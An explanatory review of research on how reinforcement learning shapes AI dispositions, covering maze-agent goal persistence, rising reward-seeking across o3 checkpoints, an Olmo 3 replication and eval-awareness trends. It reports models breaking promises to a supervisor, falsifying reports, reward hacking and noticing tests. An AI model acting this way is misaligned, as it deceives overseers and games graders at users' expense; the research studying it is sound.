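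In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether early goals persist. They used PPO to train 12 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then retrained copies of them on a second object to produce 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

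The agents' preferences were surprisingly coherent. In about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape.

After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even if the second goal did not share them. If the two goals had one feature in common, training strengthened the preference for that feature, and agents valued the second goal's other feature much less. Reversing the order of two such goals could significantly change the final preferences.

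This is good evidence for path dependence, but the pipelines varied in their goals, task order and, in a later set, whether there were distracting objects, not in their baselines. Task order can affect the outcome even if every update is exact, because each stage starts from whatever the previous one produced. Path dependence is necessary for a baseline to affect the outcome of on-policy training, but it isn't sufficient.

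Their predictive model supports this distinction. It represents an agent's goals with a few hidden variables and updates them by gradient ascent on an approximate training objective, without simulating individual samples. Another 190 pipelines, including those with distractors, brought the total to 298 agents, and the model predicted the agents' preferences well, even for unseen types of pipeline. Much of the outcome was therefore predictable from average pressures and the order in which agents met them. However, there was only one agent per pipeline, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how much two runs of the same pipeline would differ by chance.

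The hint experiments of Soubki and colleagues included repeated runs, some of which ended very differently under the same conditions. But every run used the same kind of baseline, so it is unknown whether a different kind would have changed how often that happened.

### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

The most detailed measurements of a disposition during a real training run come from Højmark and colleagues. They wanted to distinguish models that follow the grader from models that follow users or developers, which is difficult because the grader usually rewards what users and developers want. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents say that the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reverse this. If both copies write in the style their documents say the grader rewards, the model is sensitive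 to what it believes the grader rewards.

They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The measurements mostly identified the right authority, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four coding evaluations.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoints. The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and mixed on two other evaluations, one of which used realistic programming exercises. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and European law against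 one another.

A test of honesty showed a larger contrast. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The difference also widened between the early and late checkpoints on a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to avoid trouble.

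The evidence from Højmark and colleagues supports the view that this run made the model more reward-seeking, at least on these tasks. They examined other explanations for the rise, including that later checkpoints might be better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and found none that adequately accounts for it. The flatter results for conflicts that don't involve the grader are further evidence against better absorption or recall as the explanation.

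The study does not compare baselines. It follows one run over time, so it can show that a disposition grew but not which part of the algorithm made it grow. Either a positive covariance between grader-following and reward or a large lead in starting probability would be enough to cause the growth. The amount of grader-following can vary between models with a history of reward hacking. On one coding preference, the average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for a reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15, compared with 2 for the original.

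The method also does not distinguish between some dispositions. It counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to a later goal. The first problem in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the same researchers, is whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. They think the strongest case that it does concerns a model that pleases its overseers to achieve a later goal.

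The attempt on Olmo 3 tested whether the effect extends to another model family, and the effect did not appear. vigji, who ran the replication during an AI safety training course, chose Olmo because its developers publish checkpoints from before and after RLVR. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, an account by one of the developers, explains that they used a variation of GRPO. They raised the upper clipping limit, which allows unlikely tokens to gain more probability from each batch. But Olmo 3 and o3 are different models with different training data and graders, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to the baseline or to clipping.

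Reinforcement learning does seem to have strengthened another disposition in Olmo. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measures how often the model remarks that someone may be testing it. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, collapsed when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rose again with RLVR. It roughly doubled between two releases that differed only by about three more weeks of RLVR. Two of the large changes came from supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which don't subtract a baseline from a reward.
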